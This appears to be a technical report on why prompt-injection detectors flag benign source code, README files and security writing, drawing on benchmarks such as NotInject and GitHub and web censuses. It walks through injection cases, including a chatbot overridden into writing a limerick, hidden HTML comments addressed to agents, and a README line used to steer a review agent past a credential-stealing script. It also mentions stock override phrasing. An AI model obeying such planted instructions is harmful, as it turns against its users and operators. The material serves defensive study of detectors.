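# False positives of prompt-injection detectors on source code, documentation and security writing

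## What an injection detector does and what its errors cost

A prompt-injection detector is a classifier that scores a piece of text before a large language model receives it. If the score reaches a set threshold, the detector flags the text, and the application usually blocks it. Prompt injection is text intended to make a language model follow instructions that its user or operator did not give. Benign text is not intended to redirect the model reading it, even if it quotes or discusses an attack. A false positive is a benign text that the detector flags. Developers trained and tuned most detectors on chat prompts, but they now run on README files, source code, database records and articles about security, where ordinary text contains instructions and sometimes quotes attacks.

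Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels, and compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing. For example, an airline might tell its chatbot to discuss only flights, and a customer might tell it to stop discussing flights and write a limerick. If the chatbot writes the limerick, the customer's text has overridden the airline's instructions.

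An indirect injection sits in material that the model reads on someone's behalf, such as a web page or a file. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summarizing application that receives the US Declaration of Independence with a request added at the end to output the word "Injected". The user then gets that word instead of a summary.

A jailbreak aims to get harmful output past a model's safety training, whereas an injection may ask for something harmless, like the limerick. The two overlap, and many detectors cover both. Meta's page for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, one of the most widely studied detectors, describes a single label, "malicious", for injections and jailbreaks. Jacob and colleagues suspect that mixing the two may increase false positives.

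### From text to verdict

When a coding agent opens a README file, the detector's tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Many small detectors accept at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words of English. Some implementations discard the rest of a longer file. Meta recommends splitting the file into segments and scanning each one. When testing Meta's models, Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, used the highest segment score as the score for the whole text. With this scoring, one suspicious-looking paragraph is enough to flag a long and otherwise ordinary document.

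The tokens go into an encoder, a neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers reflecting the tokens around it. DeBERTa, from Microsoft, is the usual choice. Developers start from a general-purpose version and fine-tune it, which means training it further on texts that carry the label "benign" or "injection". A last layer reduces the encoder's output to two numbers, one per label. These are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

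$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{inj}}}}{e^{z_{\text{inj}}} + e^{z_{\text{ben}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{inj}} - z_{\text{ben}})}}$$

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 7 gives 0.999. Large gaps are common, so scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1. In Meta's examples, a two-word greeting scores 0.001 and an order to disregard earlier instructions scores 1.000. The score has the form of a probability, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it behaves like one on text unlike the training data.

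The detector then applies a threshold. At the common default of 0.5, it chooses the label with the larger logit. Jacob and colleagues object that this rule treats false alarms and missed attacks as equally bad, although nearly all traffic is benign. They instead set the threshold to meet a target false-positive rate.

What happens next depends on the application. In the setup studied in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), the detector is a gateway that passes text scoring below the threshold to the language model unaltered and blocks text scoring above it. The gateway receives one string at a time, keeps no record of earlier ones, and has no information about who wrote the README or what the user asked for. It therefore has to determine from the string alone whether a sentence in the file is an order to the model or an example of such an order.

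### Kinds of detector

The simplest detectors are keyword rules. Shire and Kim built one that flags any text matching a pattern for one of four signs of attack: phrases that override instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt, role-play triggers and marks of encoded text. It raised no false alarms on their ordinary test set but caught only 3.5% of the injections, so they kept it as a lower bound.

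Most detectors used in practice are small encoders of the kind just described. Those that recur in the research are ProtectAI's detector (versions from 2023 and 2024), PIGuard (2025), and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which comes in two sizes. They use little enough compute to run on every text, and they require no change to the language model they protect.

General safety classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard, a language model trained to sort text by a list of harms, are broader than injection detectors, and injection is not their main target. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard caught 42% of the injections in Shire and Kim's ordinary test set. Shire and Kim also class Prompt Guard 2 as a general safety classifier because its training goes beyond injection, but Liu classes it as an injection detector. The sections below follow Liu, whose grouping matches how people deploy Prompt Guard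 2. A "guard model" is any model that screens the inputs or outputs of another.

A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted with a text and a question about it. Liu gave two judges, with seven and eight billion parameters, the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the answer. A judge can use the user's request, which an ordinary encoder never receives, but every text must pass through a model about forty times the size of a typical DeBERTa detector.

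### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector scores a test set of 100 injections and 1,000 benign texts. The counts below are invented and show the results of applying two different thresholds to the same scores.

| | Flagged at 0.5 | Passed at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.98 | Passed at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 injections | 80 | 20 | 55 | 45 |
| 1,000 benign texts | 50 | 950 | 10 | 990 |

Recall, which many papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of injections that the detector flags. At a threshold of 0.5 it is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts that the detector flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Recall and FPR together make up an operating point. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are injections, here 80 out of 130, or 62%. Unlike recall and FPR, precision depends on how common injections are in the traffic, so it will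 be higher on a test set with a larger share of attacks than real traffic has.

Raising the threshold to 0.98 cuts the FPR to 1% and recall to 55%. Researchers call this recall figure "recall at 1% FPR", and it has become a standard way to compare detectors. Liu prefers it because an agent's detector processes far more benign tool outputs than injected ones, so only thresholds with a low FPR are usable. But Liu chose each threshold using the same benign texts as the evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose a threshold in advance.

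AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the fraction of all pairs of one injection and one benign text in which the injection scores higher, with ties counting half. There are 100,000 such pairs here, so a count of 94,000 gives an AUROC of 0.94. A detector that ranks every injection above every benign text gets 1, and one that scores at random gets 0.5.

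AUROC averages over the whole range of false-positive rates, including rates no operator would accept, so it can rank the wrong detector higher. On Jacob and colleagues' benchmark, Meta's first Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.874 and InjecGuard (an earlier name for PIGuard) had 0.765. But at a 1% false-positive rate, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of injections and Prompt Guard caught 12.8%.

### In front of a chatbot and inside an agent

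A detector in front of a chatbot screens what people type. Jacob and colleagues treat all such conversation as benign because, they reason, users are unlikely to attack themselves and there is no application prompt to subvert. They are concerned with indirect injection, which excludes the airline's limerick. If they are right about the traffic, nearly every flag on chat is a false alarm. This matters most to a company that screens all requests to its model, because chat and application data arrive together. A developer who screens only one application's requests has an easier problem.

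A false positive in a chatbot blocks a harmless message. The user can see the refusal and rephrase, so a single error is a minor nuisance, but frequent errors are a larger problem. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 2.9% of benign texts at its default threshold on the PromptShield benchmark, and Jacob and colleagues doubt that any model provider would want to block 3% of harmless use.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as those that open files, search mail or query databases. A detector inside an agent screens each tool output, the text a tool returns, before the model receives it. Misses are more serious here because an injection may lead the agent to send money or forward a file. False alarms are more serious too. Liu describes a simulated banking task in which the user asks an agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns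 a one-line message confirming the update, and PIGuard scores that message 1.00. If the deployment drops flagged outputs or stops for human review, the agent does not finish the task, although nothing malicious happened. Nobody is there to rephrase the message, and a database will return the same words next time.

False alarms also add up when a detector checks each tool output in an agent's task. With an FPR of 1% and twenty outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, if the errors are independent. They probably cluster, since a tool that triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger others, so the share of affected tasks would be lower, though still far above 1%. Liu therefore counts blocked tasks as well as flagged outputs.

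How much an FPR matters depends on what the system does after flagging something, and blocking is not the only option. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent in which an injection probe scans file reads, web fetches and shell output. If something looks like an attack, the probe lets the text through but adds a warning to the agent's context. A false positive then makes the agent more suspicious than it should be, which could matter if the flagged file holds instructions it ought to follow, but the task continues. Anthropic's published error rates are for a separate classifier that checks the agent's actions. A false positive there usually leads to one retry, which Anthropic says is why long sessions can survive these errors.

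### Three meanings of "calibration drift"

A detector that works on chat prompts may fail on documentation because of miscalibration, operating-point shift or ranking failure. The term "calibration drift" can refer to any of the three, but they need different fixes, so this report names them separately.

Miscalibration means that scores no longer match frequencies. For example, perhaps eight in ten texts that scored 0.8 used to be injections, and now three in ten are. Medicine uses the term in the same sense. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* defines calibration drift as worsening agreement between observed and predicted event rates. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study by Davis and colleagues, who built models of kidney injury from patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to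 2012. The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, with a c-statistic (medicine's name for AUROC) of around 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. Miscalibration misleads anyone who reads a score as a probability, but it doesn't necessarily change what a detector flags. If injections become rarer and nothing else changes, a smaller share of the texts that score 0.8 are injections, but recall and FPR stay the same at every threshold.

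An operating-point shift occurs when a fixed threshold yields a different FPR or recall on new text. *SpecGuard* (2026), a paper on a detector for hidden triggers in language models, uses the term "calibration drift" for this. The detector's readings on clean text moved as the task changed from chat to mathematics, code and summarization, but clean and triggered inputs remained largely separable. The paper's remedy is to choose a new threshold on representative traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals. For one of them, a threshold set to flag 5% of curated benign prompts flagged between 12% and 27% of benign prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

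Ranking failure is worse than operating-point shift because no threshold can fix it. Benign texts and injections get scores in the same range, or the benign texts score higher. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) compares the two failures. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of benign chat-style prompts, then applied it unchanged to emails and tables. The false-positive rate of the larger Prompt Guard 2 rose from 1% to 14.5% on the clean documents. Its AUROC for separating them from documents carrying scams or misinformation was still 0.894, so a higher threshold could recover much of the loss. The rate for ProtectAI's second version rose to 39.7%, and its AUROC on the same comparison was 0.444, which means a clean document was more likely than not to score higher than an injected one.

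Biswas appended each injection to the end of its document and cut inputs at 512 tokens, so the detector never received the injection in longer documents. This could move the last AUROC figure towards 0.5, but it probably wouldn't push it below 0.5.

A detector's ranking can also fail on one kind of text while working on all others. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a DeBERTa detector that reached an AUROC of 0.998 on its ordinary test set. In the training run they examined, it scored 32% of benign prompts about security and model behaviour at 0.9 or higher, well within the range of its scores for real injections.

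## Legitimate text that looks like an attack

The benign security prompts that Shire and Kim's detector scored so highly shared much of their vocabulary with attacks. Detectors can also mistake other benign text for an injection because developers use it to test for injections, because it contains instructions, or merely because its form is unusual.

| Why the text resembles an attack | Examples | What shows that it is benign |
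|---|---|---|
| It quotes an attack | Security articles, vulnerability reports, lists of attack strings, writeups of capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contests | The words around the quotation |
| It tests for an attack | Sample inputs for a detector, or for a sanitizer (code that cleans input) | Its place in a test suite |
| It gives orders | Installation steps, issue templates, notes to coding agents | Who wrote it, whose agent reads it and what the user asked for |
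| It has an unusual form | Machine-generated markers, text laid out like an injection | The absence of any instruction to a model |

Of the clues in the right-hand column, the detector usually receives the words around a quotation but not the author's identity or the user's request.

### Using an instruction and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. Someone who tells a guest "Close the door" uses the sentence, while a grammar book that prints it as an example of the imperative mentions it. Likewise, an attacker uses an injection to instruct a model, while a vulnerability report that quotes the injection only mentions it, even though the words can be identical. Test samples are mentions too, but they often appear as a bare list of strings, with perhaps only a file name to show their purpose.

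*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) calls use versus mention an unsolved problem. Corll tested a simple detector that weighs short character sequences on benign whitepapers, CTF writeups and red-team documents. At its default threshold, it flagged 51.9% of them. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model, which takes context into account, flagged 21.3%. Context evidently helps, but Corll considers this rate still far too high for production use.

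People seem to find the distinction much easier than detectors do. Shire and a second annotator separately labelled 200 of Shire and Kim's benign security-related prompts, and agreed on whether 199 of them were benign. Agreement was easier to reach because the sample came from a set chosen to be benign, but the result still suggests that the text usually contains enough information to recognise a quotation, and that detectors fail to use it. Splitting a long document into segments can remove some of that information, since the sentence that introduces a quotation may end up in a different segment from the quotation.

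### Benign text that gives orders

An installation guide gives instructions for the reader to carry out. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors typically treat any instruction in the screened text as malicious. Their example is a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker and gets back the advice to simplify complex sentences, which is an instruction but helps with the task.

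They propose three classes of text instead of two. A text may contain an instruction that tries to override the intended task, an instruction consistent with the task, or no relevant instruction. The class depends on both the text and the higher-priority instruction that sets the task, such as the user's request. For example, advice to simplify sentences is consistent with a request to edit an essay but conflicts with a request to copy out a legal statement word for word.

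Jia and colleagues also point out that the usual benchmarks contain almost no benign text with instructions in it. A detector can therefore score well by learning to recognise instructions in general, and its false positives will go unnoticed until it is used on text such as an installation guide. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) did include such text in its test of a layered defence for systems that retrieve documents. The defence interfered with 5.7% of benign retrievals, and most of those errors involved instruction-like language, such as technical documentation describing system commands.

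Harmful instructions in README files are hard to detect, even for people. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark by adding harmful steps to the setup instructions in 500 real README files. None of the 15 people in their user study detected the additions. They also tested 12 rule-based defences and 6 based on language models, and neither type detected the harmful steps reliably without an unacceptable number of false positives. Legitimate setup instructions also involve downloading and running things, so a harmful step needn't look different from the steps around it.

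### Benign text with an unusual form

Some false positives have little to do with a text's content. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that work on a language model's internal activations. Across six open models, standard probes flagged 92–98% of harmless text formatted like an injection, probably because a classifier learns whatever separates its training examples. In the standard evaluation, text length and position in the conversation were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91–0.98, so a probe could score well without learning what an injection is. Text detectors differ from these probes, but they also learn from examples and can pick up the same sort of shortcut.

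Detectors also flag text that has no obvious resemblance to an attack. Liu excluded two older detectors, from deepset and fmops, because they flagged every benign README segment in the test. The fmops detector also flagged two of five plain sentences, similar to remarks about the weather. In Shire and Kim's tests, a classifier based on word frequencies caught as many injections in legal texts as elsewhere, but it also flagged 25% of benign legal texts because it had not learned to treat legal prose as ordinary.

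### What keyword searches find

Counts of how often each kind of text causes false alarms are scarce. Some of the most detailed come from *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a November 2026 census of GitHub. Nakibly and Babo first searched one month of issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they removed output from AI review tools and anything written by a repository's owner, 123 matches remained. They read these and judged 116 to be false positives.

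Fifty-three of the 116 were ordinary English that happened to resemble an attack, such as a sentence containing the words "new instructions". Another 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of sanitizers or detectors. The remaining 22 were notices against AI, checklists and games. The coincidental matches are mostly due to keyword matching, and a detector that processes the whole sentence should avoid many of them, although trigger words mislead trained detectors too. The 41 quotations and tests are harder to classify because they may contain a complete attack.

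These figures mean that 94% of the matches were wrong, not that the search had an FPR of 94%. Its FPR must have been very small, since a month of GitHub text produced only 123 candidates after filtering. Most matches were still wrong because real injections were even rarer.

Google found the same problem on the wider web, as reported in *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026). A naive search for known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, returned mostly benign text, though Google gives no percentage. Much of this text was in research papers, educational posts and security articles. Google's team then had the Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage belonged to the narrative of its page or was out of place, and people checked the results. This test applies the use–mention distinction, since a quoted attack fits into an article about attacks.

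For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. After review they accepted 12,075 as injections, so 57% of the matches were false positives. They list tutorials, documentation, source-code examples and news articles among the benign matches, but don't say how many there were of each. As a final test, they checked whether the words functioned as an instruction to a model or were descriptive, quoted or explanatory.

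The 57% figure probably understates how often keyword matches are false on ordinary pages. Khodayari and colleagues automatically accepted every match in an HTTP header (technical information a server sends with a page) as genuine, on the grounds that such phrases have no normal use there. At least 5,408 of the accepted matches were in headers. Of the other 22,452 matches, 15,785 were false, or about 70%.

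Nakibly and Babo count anti-AI notices as false positives, while Khodayari and colleagues count many directives against AI reuse of a page as injections. The two teams would therefore label some of the same sentences differently, so the gap between 94% and 70% is not a reliable measure of how much harder GitHub is than the web.

### What language models flag

For the census, Nakibly and Babo abandoned keyword searches and looked for hidden text. For example, GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but an agent that receives the raw file gets them. They collected about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, and passed those with hidden text through two language models, a template check and a manual review.

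| Stage | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| Items with hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger language model | 13,141 |
| Left after the template check | 5,251 |
| Validated by human reviewers | 2,281 |

The template check removed 7,890 items, 60% of what the stronger model had kept. Many projects provide a template for new issues and pull requests, with hidden comments that explain how to fill it in. GitHub copies the template into each new item. The models received only the title, the hidden text and a few facts about the item, so the project's guidance looked like text that the person filing the item had hidden.

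Even among the 2,281 validated items, which were hidden texts addressed to AI agents, only 43 were attacks. Projects used two thirds of the texts to coordinate their own agents. Others were instructions for contributors' agents to leave part of a form to a human, or requests for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese.

The models were especially poor at identifying attacks. Of the 1,019 items they labelled as attacks that remained after the template check, only 32 were attacks. Reviewers rejected 830 as not findings of any kind. Another 101 were messages from a project to its own agents, written in a commanding tone that resembled an attack. The models also put 11 real attacks in a less serious category.

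Nakibly and Babo scanned the README files of the two million most-starred repositories, and a language model flagged hidden text in 1,864 of them. They counted 107 repositories with text aimed at agents, including one found by decoding invisible characters by hand rather than through the model. Four of the 107 contained attacks. Almost a thousand of the false alarms were tags from documentation generators or notices telling people not to edit a generated file.

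These results don't give an error rate for the small detectors described earlier. The models were general-purpose, and the researchers had told the first one to flag anything doubtful. The README prompt was also deliberately broad, covering any text that could steer an agent, whatever the author meant. The pipeline excluded everything that GitHub displays, including text in code blocks, where commands in READMEs and examples in security articles normally appear.

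When attacks are rare, a filter with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the items it flags. The first model flagged 0.7% of the items with hidden text, so its false-positive rate on them can't have been much above 0.7%, which many vendors would be happy with. After a second model and a template check, 97% of the attack labels were still wrong, because there were only 43 attacks to find.

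### Why the victim matters

Nakibly and Babo counted a text as an attack, regardless of its wording, if it tried to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. Under this rule, a project is only configuring its own issue-sorting agent when it tells the agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking the project.

Knowing who wrote an injection does not always settle whether it is an attack. The census excluded injections that owners planted in their own repositories to test their own agents, because these tests have no victim. But an owner who hides an instruction in a README to misdirect visitors' agents is attacking the visitors, and one of the README attacks came from the project's lead developer.

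Reviewers needed information from outside the text to apply the rule. They looked at the whole item on GitHub, the repository and sometimes its code, and they traced projects' hidden messages to the programs or prompts that used them. They didn't accept a statement in the text as proof that it was harmless. If a text was described as a security test but contained instructions for an agent to run commands, they generally still counted it as an attack, because anyone can write such a description.

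As Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, point out, most filters decide from the untrusted text alone. This puts a limit on what they can do. A text-only detector gives the same score to the same string every time. If the string is benign when a maintainer writes it and hostile when a stranger does, any threshold will either flag both or pass both, and one of the two decisions will be wrong. More generally, suppose that a fraction $q$ of a string's occurrences are hostile. A detector that always flags the string is wrong in a fraction $1-q$ of cases, and one that always passes it is wrong in a fraction $q$. The lowest possible error rate on that string is therefore

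$$\min(q,\ 1-q).$$

A larger model or more training data can't reduce these errors. At best, the detector would learn to give the string a score of exactly $q$, and it would still make the errors despite being perfectly calibrated.

A README might contain this invented line: "AI agents: run `make setup` before editing any file." A detector might receive it in the four situations below.

- A maintainer wrote the line for the project's own coding agent. It is part of the agent's configuration, so it is benign.
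- A visitor asks a coding assistant to install the project, and the assistant opens the README. The line helps with what the visitor asked for. It is benign as long as the setup script does what it should.
- A blog post on writing documentation for agents reproduces the line as an example, and someone asks an assistant to summarise the post. The post only mentions the instruction, so it is benign.
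- A stranger submits a pull request that changes the setup script to steal credentials. The project's review agent, whose job is only to comment on the change, opens the README and finds the line. Here the stranger is relying on it to make the project's agent act against the project, so it is hostile.

A better detector could recognise the blog post from the sentences around the example, but it couldn't tell the maintainer's README from the one in the pull request, because the two files may be identical. The difference lies in the script, who changed it, and what the agent's operator wanted.

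Suppose detectors scan this line 1,000 times and five of those cases are hostile. Always flagging the line stops five attacks but causes 995 false alarms, while always passing it causes no false alarms but misses all five attacks. The second policy makes far fewer errors, but a company whose agents hold valuable credentials might reasonably prefer the first. Choosing between them requires more information than the text and the detector's accuracy.

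None of these studies measured how much real text is ambiguous in this way, so the amount is unknown. The limit probably matters little for the crudest attacks, because an order to send a project's passwords to an unknown server has few innocent uses outside quotations and tests, and those often come with enough context to identify them. It matters most for everyday instructions, such as to run a script, skip a check or apply a label, which are common in project documentation.

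## Tests built from trigger words

Sharing a word is the simplest way benign text can resemble an attack, and the easiest to test. A researcher can write harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks and count how many a detector flags. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) did this with NotInject, a set of 339 benign sentences that many later studies have reused. NotInject measures over-defense, which means flagging benign text because it resembles an attack. The same paper introduced the detector now called PIGuard.

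### How Li and Liu built NotInject

Li and Liu started with one collection of attacks and one of ordinary requests to language models. They counted the words in each collection and ranked them from most to least frequent. For each word $w$, they then calculated

$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w),$$

where $R_b$ is the word's rank in the benign collection and $R_m$ is its rank in the malicious one. To take invented numbers, if "ignore" is the 40th most frequent word in attacks and the 2,500th in benign text, the difference is 2,460. The words with the largest differences became candidates.

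This method compares ranks, not frequencies, so it is noisy for rare words. A word that ranks 9,000th in benign text and 5,000th in attacks has a difference of 4,000, which puts it ahead of "ignore" even if it occurs only a few times in either collection. The candidates therefore needed filtering. Li and Liu asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether each word was especially frequent in attacks. Three people with security expertise then rated the remaining words from 1 to 5, and Li and Liu kept the 113 with an average above 3 as trigger words.

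GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 benign sentences containing one of the words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three. The model checked the sentences for anything that could work as an injection, and people then reviewed them. The final 339 sentences consist of 126 everyday questions, 87 technical sentences, 42 creative requests and 84 multilingual sentences.

Li and Liu illustrate the problem with the sentence "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", which version 2 of ProtectAI's detector classified as an injection. They plotted the detector's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it draws on each token, and found most of the weight on "ignore". PIGuard's attention weights were spread across the sentence, and it classified the sentence as benign. The plot is consistent with the word causing the error but doesn't prove it, because attention doesn't show which tokens change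 a score, as Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Reconstructed*.

### The results in 2024

Every sentence in NotInject is benign, so every flag is a false positive. The last column below gives each model's average recall on two sets of attacks.

| Model | FPR, one word | FPR, two words | FPR, three words | FPR, all 339 | Recall on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
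| deepset | 95% | 93% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| fmops | 95% | 95% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 24% | 52% | 54% | 43% | 49% |
| GPT-4o, used as a judge | 4% | 14% | 21% | 13% | 79% |
| PIGuard | 9% | 11% | 19% | 13% | 77% |
| Lakera Guard, a commercial detector | 10% | 7% | 20% | 12% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 28% |

These figures are now mostly of historical interest, since Meta has replaced Prompt Guard 1 and few people would choose the deepset or fmops detectors today. Prompt Guard 1 flagged 336 of the 339 sentences, but only 2.9% of the benign texts in the PromptShield benchmark. Trigger words may account for much of this gap, but it could also depend on which labels each test counted as a flag. Prompt Guard 1 had a separate "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, and counting it as a flag will produce many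 more false positives. Meta later dropped the label as too broad to be useful.

A quarter of NotInject is multilingual, and ProtectAI says its detector doesn't handle non-English prompts, which put it at a disadvantage. This can't explain all of its errors, though. It flagged 147 sentences, so even if those included all 84 multilingual ones, at least 63 were among the other 255.

Li and Liu compare accuracy on NotInject with the 50% expected from random guessing. This is a poor baseline because every item in the test is benign, so a detector that never flags anything gets a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 had the best NotInject accuracy in the table but caught only 28% of attacks.

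### Newer results

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues published a breakdown of false positives by number of trigger words for eight guard models at a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the number of false positives among the 113 sentences in each group.

| Model | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 (0.88%) | 4 (3.54%) |
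| WildGuard | 1 (0.88%) | 1 (0.88%) | 3 (2.65%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 (2.65%) |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 (1.77%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.88%) |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All eight are general safety classifiers rather than dedicated injection detectors, so their low rates don't show that injection detectors have improved since 2024. Llama Guard 3 made a single error on a three-word sentence in both studies.

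General classifiers are less likely to treat "ignore" as suspicious, but they have trigger words of their own. WildGuard flagged only 1.5% of NotInject but 23% of PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own model, compares how well a text fits the label "safe" with how well it fits "unsafe", rather than predicting a label directly. They see its lack of errors as evidence that it relies less on superficial cues. But ShieldGemma, a conventional classifier, also made no errors. Lek and colleagues don't report recall on injections alongside these figures, and a model that missed every injection could get the same result.

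The finding that errors rise with the number of trigger words is well supported for Granite Guardian. If its 14 errors on the one-word and three-word sentences had fallen at random, there would be less than a 1% chance of 12 or more landing in the three-word group. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3Guard, since four random errors would all land in that group about 6% of the time. The groups also differ in subject. The one-word group has 58 everyday questions and 16 technical ones, while the three-word group has 19 everyday questions and 41 technical ones. Some of the apparent effect of extra trigger words may therefore come from technical language.

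In its documentation for current injection detectors, Mozilla.ai reports an FPR of 8.4% for PIGuard, on the page *PIGuard*, and 3.2% for Meta's newer detector, on the page *Prompt Guard 2*. Neither rate corresponds to a whole number of errors out of 339, but 8 and 3 errors out of 95 match, so Mozilla.ai probably used a subset. A difference of five errors would be weak evidence that Prompt Guard 2 is better. Prompt Guard 2 also did much worse than PIGuard on a collection of injections from deepset, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.24 against 0.80.

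A detector can do well on NotInject without analyzing what the sentences mean. The baseline in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a set of fixed text patterns, flagged only 3 of the 339 sentences (0.9%). This is far below GPT-4o's rate in 2024, probably because the patterns match whole phrases and NotInject mostly tests single words. Adding another detection technique raised the count to 13.

### Trigger words in an application's context

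*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) placed NotInject's trigger words in requests to six assistants, for shopping, Covid questions, films, shares, travel and Python programming, whereas NotInject's own sentences don't belong to any particular application. Each benign prompt opens with an ordinary question for the assistant, continues with a phrase containing trigger words, and ends with a harmless further instruction. The attacks in the benchmark have the same structure, so the benign prompts resemble them in form as well as vocabulary.

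Some of the prompts are worded in ways few people would write, because GPT-4o had to include the trigger words when it generated them. One travel prompt asks for flights from New York to Los Angeles, adds "Devoid of any layovers?" and then asks the assistant to prioritise airlines with environmental initiatives. A Python prompt moves from one request to the next with the words "once that's obeyed".

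Results varied widely with context. ProtectAI's second version flagged 27% of the Python prompts, 43% of the film prompts and 82% of the travel prompts. The deepset detector did the opposite, flagging all of the Python prompts and 17% of the travel prompts. An average over the six assistants would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for any one of them. GPT-4o, used as a judge, flagged between 3% and 13%, but it may have had an advantage because it had written the prompts. People agreed with its classifications about 90% of the time, so differences of a few percentage points could come from disputable labels.

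Two rows of the published results are probably wrong. PIGuard, under its old name, appears to flag about 99% of benign prompts and miss about 99% of attacks for five of the six assistants. Reversing its answers would make it an excellent detector, which suggests that the "benign" and "injection" labels were swapped. The fmops detector appears to flag nothing, although it flagged 94% of NotInject and every benign README segment in Liu's test. Neither row is safe to use, although Kholkar and Ahuja interpret PIGuard's figures as a real weakness.

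### What the makers report

Developers often choose a detector from its model card, the page where its makers describe it. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* covers both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. On English text, at a 1% false positive rate, the larger model has a recall of 97.5% and the smaller one 88.7%, compared with 21.2% for Prompt Guard 1.

The 1% is a condition of the test, not a finding about the detector, and Meta doesn't publish the thresholds that produce it. Its sample code uses the default threshold of 0.5, but the card gives no FPR for that setting. Meta describes the test data only as a private benchmark built from datasets it did not use in training, so readers can't tell whether the benign part includes code, documentation or security writing.

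Meta warns that results depend on the mix of benign and malicious inputs, and recommends fine-tuning the detector on an application's own data. Liu's tests on three other benchmarks support this warning, as the larger model's recall at the same 1% FPR was 69%, 58% and 10%.

Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* gives neither an FPR nor a threshold. It reports an accuracy of 95.25%, a precision of 91.59% and a recall of 99.74% on 20,000 prompts from datasets outside the training data. These three figures are enough to work out the FPR. For every 1,000 injections, the recall implies 2.6 misses and the precision implies 91.6 false alarms, or 94.2 errors in total. The accuracy implies 950 errors overall, so there must have been about 10,090 injections and 9,910 benign prompts. About 924 of the benign prompts were false alarms, which gives

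$$\text{FPR} \approx \frac{924}{9{,}910} \approx 9.3\%.$$

The same calculation gives about 10% for the first version, so the second was only slightly better on this test. The second version's FPR is roughly 0.1% on the evaluation set that Protect AI used during development. The detector had learned to recognise benign text similar to its training data, but made far more errors on other benign text.

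Protect AI's *NEW to LLM Guard*, the announcement of the second version, adds that the 20,000 prompts came from three datasets but doesn't name them. The card also advises against using the detector on system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) because it produces false positives there. System prompts are benign text that gives orders, so instructions written for coding agents could well cause false positives too.

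Jacob and colleagues report that their detector, PromptShield, catches 65.3% of injections at an FPR of 0.1%. They say the benign data consists of chat conversations, instruction-following tasks and short Python problems. It includes no README files or security articles, so the 0.1% may not hold for those.

### How much a low rate proves

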